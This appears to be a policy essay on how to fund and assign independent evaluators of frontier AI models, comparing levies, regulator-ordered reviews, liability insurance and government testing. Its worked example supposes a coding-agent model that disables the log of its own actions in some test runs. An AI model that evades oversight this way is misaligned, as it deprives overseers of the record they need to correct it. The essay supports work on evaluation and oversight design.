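The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and later amendments require companies listed in the United States and broker-dealers to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors. Those that don't pay face legal action. The fee shows that a legislature can make an industry fund its overseers without letting each company decide how much to give. But the fee pays for the inspectors who check the auditors, while companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves, so it is a good precedent for how to collect money for AI evaluations but not for how to assign evaluators.

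Drug companies have helped pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992. The agency's own staff do the reviews, so companies can't choose their reviewers. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over targets such as review speed. A levy on AI developers that expired regularly would give them a similar chance to bargain.

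Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) separates payment from control in another way. When it is worried about a financial firm, it can order an independent review by a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm. The firm under review pays. Either it or the FCA appoints the reviewer, but the FCA must have nominated or approved anyone the firm appoints. The FCA also decides what the review must cover.

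An AI regulator with this power could have ordered an investigation of the Hugging Face incident and written the questions itself, instead of leaving OpenAI to agree on seven questions with the outsiders it invited. This would not have required a permanent fund. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea for disputed findings and extra assessments, and note that lawmakers would have to define when a regulator may order one. The main weakness is that a reviewer may hope to sell the firm other services later.

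### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on their judgements of risk. Inspection and insurance have developed together before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜVs, German organisations that now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices, as Tech Policy Press recounts.

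An insurer might want an honest evaluation because underestimating a risk can lead it to charge too little. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million in insured damage, an expected cost of $10 million a year. If a lenient evaluator convinces the insurer that the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the insurer will expect a cost of $2.5 million and may undercharge by $7.5 million a year. A verifier hired by the developer loses nothing directly from this mistake. The developer can still shop for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that ignores a danger to win its business has to pay for the resulting damage.

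An insurer's financial incentive to reduce harm covers only the losses it would have to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but a policy that pays at most $2 billion costs the insurer only $2 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to care about just 0.4 per cent of the expected harm. A higher limit wouldn't help much if the insurer would go bankrupt before reaching it.

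Insurers also need evidence to set prices. A car insurer can study millions of accidents, but a new model has no history of claims, and tests may be a poor substitute. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. Claims could also arrive together, since a single fault in a popular model might harm thousands of customers. Koivula and Tlaie see the systemic and global nature of AI risks as a serious obstacle to using insurance, and they call for strong liability laws to make it work. Without such laws, insurers may not have to pay for much of the harm.

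The American system for nuclear accidents offers a partial solution. Operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, they all contribute to a second layer of compensation. Under a similar law, AI developers would lose money if a rival had a serious accident, so each would want its rivals' evaluators to be strict. But the nuclear law caps the industry's total liability, and the damage from the worst AI accident might exceed any cap that developers could afford.

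Insurance is therefore best suited to harms that are fairly frequent and easy to trace, such as data leaks or bad medical advice. An insurer would have much less reason to investigate whether a model could help start a pandemic, the kind of risk most proposed American audits are meant to address.

### Testing by the government

The US government already evaluates some AI models. UPI (2026) reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. National security agencies are also developing secret tests of models' hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold. The government then asks developers that have volunteered to take part for up to 30 days' access to those models before they are released to selected "trusted partners".

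Government testers don't need a developer's money, and they can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, two of the advantages that Stein and colleagues identified. But these testers are hard to check. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't know the test criteria, who the trusted partners are or how the government reached its conclusions. The NSA also helps to write the tests that its director later applies.

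*Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, a memo FAS published in October 2026, proposes dividing these roles. Federally funded research centres, which are nonprofits with long-term government contracts, would run the tests. For each threshold, they would report whether a model exceeded it, fell below it or was undetermined, and the NSA director would still decide what to do. The centres already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so developers can't become their customers. But the Defense Department, which also buys AI, would pay them, so a centre might feel pressure to clear a model that the department wanted to use.

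The memo's rough estimate is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations. After the first year, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. Brundage and colleagues expect private audits with moderate assurance to cost about the same, so neither option is clearly cheaper.

Hiring may be harder than finding the money. Another FAS proposal, for a National AI Laboratory, says that new PhD graduates who join AI companies often earn twice the government's usual pay cap, and that senior researchers can earn five times the cap or more. Research centres outside the civil service can pay more, which is one reason FAS favours them.

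The government could also do less testing itself and check private evaluators' work instead. In 2024, NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* recommended that the federal government give independent auditors more support and build its own capacity as a backstop. A public team that repeated one in five private evaluations would need far fewer experts than one that did them all.

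### One bad result under four arrangements

Suppose an evaluator runs a new model as a coding agent 300 times. In 12 runs, the model switches off the log of its actions and keeps working. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks.

In a licensed market, the developer might fix the fault and ask for another test, or it might withhold the report and hire another evaluator. If the model disables the log in 4 per cent of runs, an evaluator who tries 20 runs has a 44 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A developer that hires three such evaluators has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report, even if all three are honest. The licensing authority could prevent developers from withholding unfavourable reports by requiring them to register every evaluation before it starts and to submit every result.

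Under the pooled fund, the developer can't replace the evaluator. The full report goes to the developer and the oversight body. The developer can dispute a finding before a panel of other evaluators or repair the fault. After a repair, the evaluator checks that it works and hasn't caused new problems. Any finding they don't settle stays on the record. The public statement gives the overall result and the limits of the test.

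None of this stops the release. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence for regulators and courts, so their effect depends on what those bodies can do. They describe a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. Under it, the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A disabled log probably wouldn't meet that threshold, even though it could hide behaviour that would.

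An insurer would ask what the fault might cost. It might raise the premium from $8 million to $15 million, or insist that the developer keep the log on a separate machine that the model can't reach. The second option would probably be cheaper for the developer and, unlike a higher premium, would fix the problem. A rival insurer could offer easier terms, but it could also demand to see earlier assessments before covering the developer. The public might never hear about the finding, because the insurer has no reason to publish it.

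Government testers might not be looking for this fault, because the tests under the executive order measure hacking ability. They might record the disabled log as a curiosity and report that the model was below the threshold. If they took it seriously, they could warn the developer privately and tell other agencies. They couldn't block the release under a voluntary scheme, and secrecy would prevent them from warning customers.

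The pooled fund handles this finding best, as long as a regulator has the power to act on it. The insurer might fix the fault faster, though. If the model had instead revealed a way to attack a power station, the government would be better placed to handle the finding.

### Costs and objections

Each of these arrangements needs people who understand advanced AI, and there aren't many. A fund that excluded everyone with a recent tie to a developer might receive only one bid for a difficult job, leaving the committee with no choice of evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would let several evaluators bid together under one lead organisation and would use part of the levy to train new ones, although training will take years to make much difference.

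An assigned evaluation also takes longer than one a developer arranges for itself. Suppose collecting and judging bids takes three weeks, testing four, the developer's response two and the retest two. The process would last 11 weeks, while Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. The developer could therefore release its next model before the report on the last one was final. The fund could avoid most of the three weeks of bidding by assigning an evaluator to a developer for two years at a time, but the evaluator would then have longer to grow friendly with the developer's staff.

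Security checks would cause further delay. The oversight body would have to examine a private evaluator's staff and computers before letting it see a developer's most valuable secrets, and work on weapons could require government clearance. These checks favour organisations that already do classified work over universities and foreign experts, who may have fewer ties to the government or the industry.

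The fund administrator could itself be captured. Developers could lobby for a smaller budget, and established evaluation firms could press for bidding rules that shut out new ones. Politicians could replace its leaders, as the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board. Fixed terms, published rules and a yearly audit of the accounts would make capture harder. Dividing the work among several bodies, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would also help, but most of those bodies don't exist yet and would compete for the same few experts.

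Developers will object to paying for an evaluator they didn't choose. Cost is a weak objection for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, though smaller developers would need the sliding scale. A better objection is that an outsider may misunderstand a complicated system or leak its design. Under the plan for a pooled fund, developers can challenge an unqualified evaluator and suggest less sensitive ways to provide the evidence, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides can't agree. An evaluator that mishandles secrets can lose its approval. If the developer still withholds something important, the evaluator can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer can't pass by refusing to cooperate.
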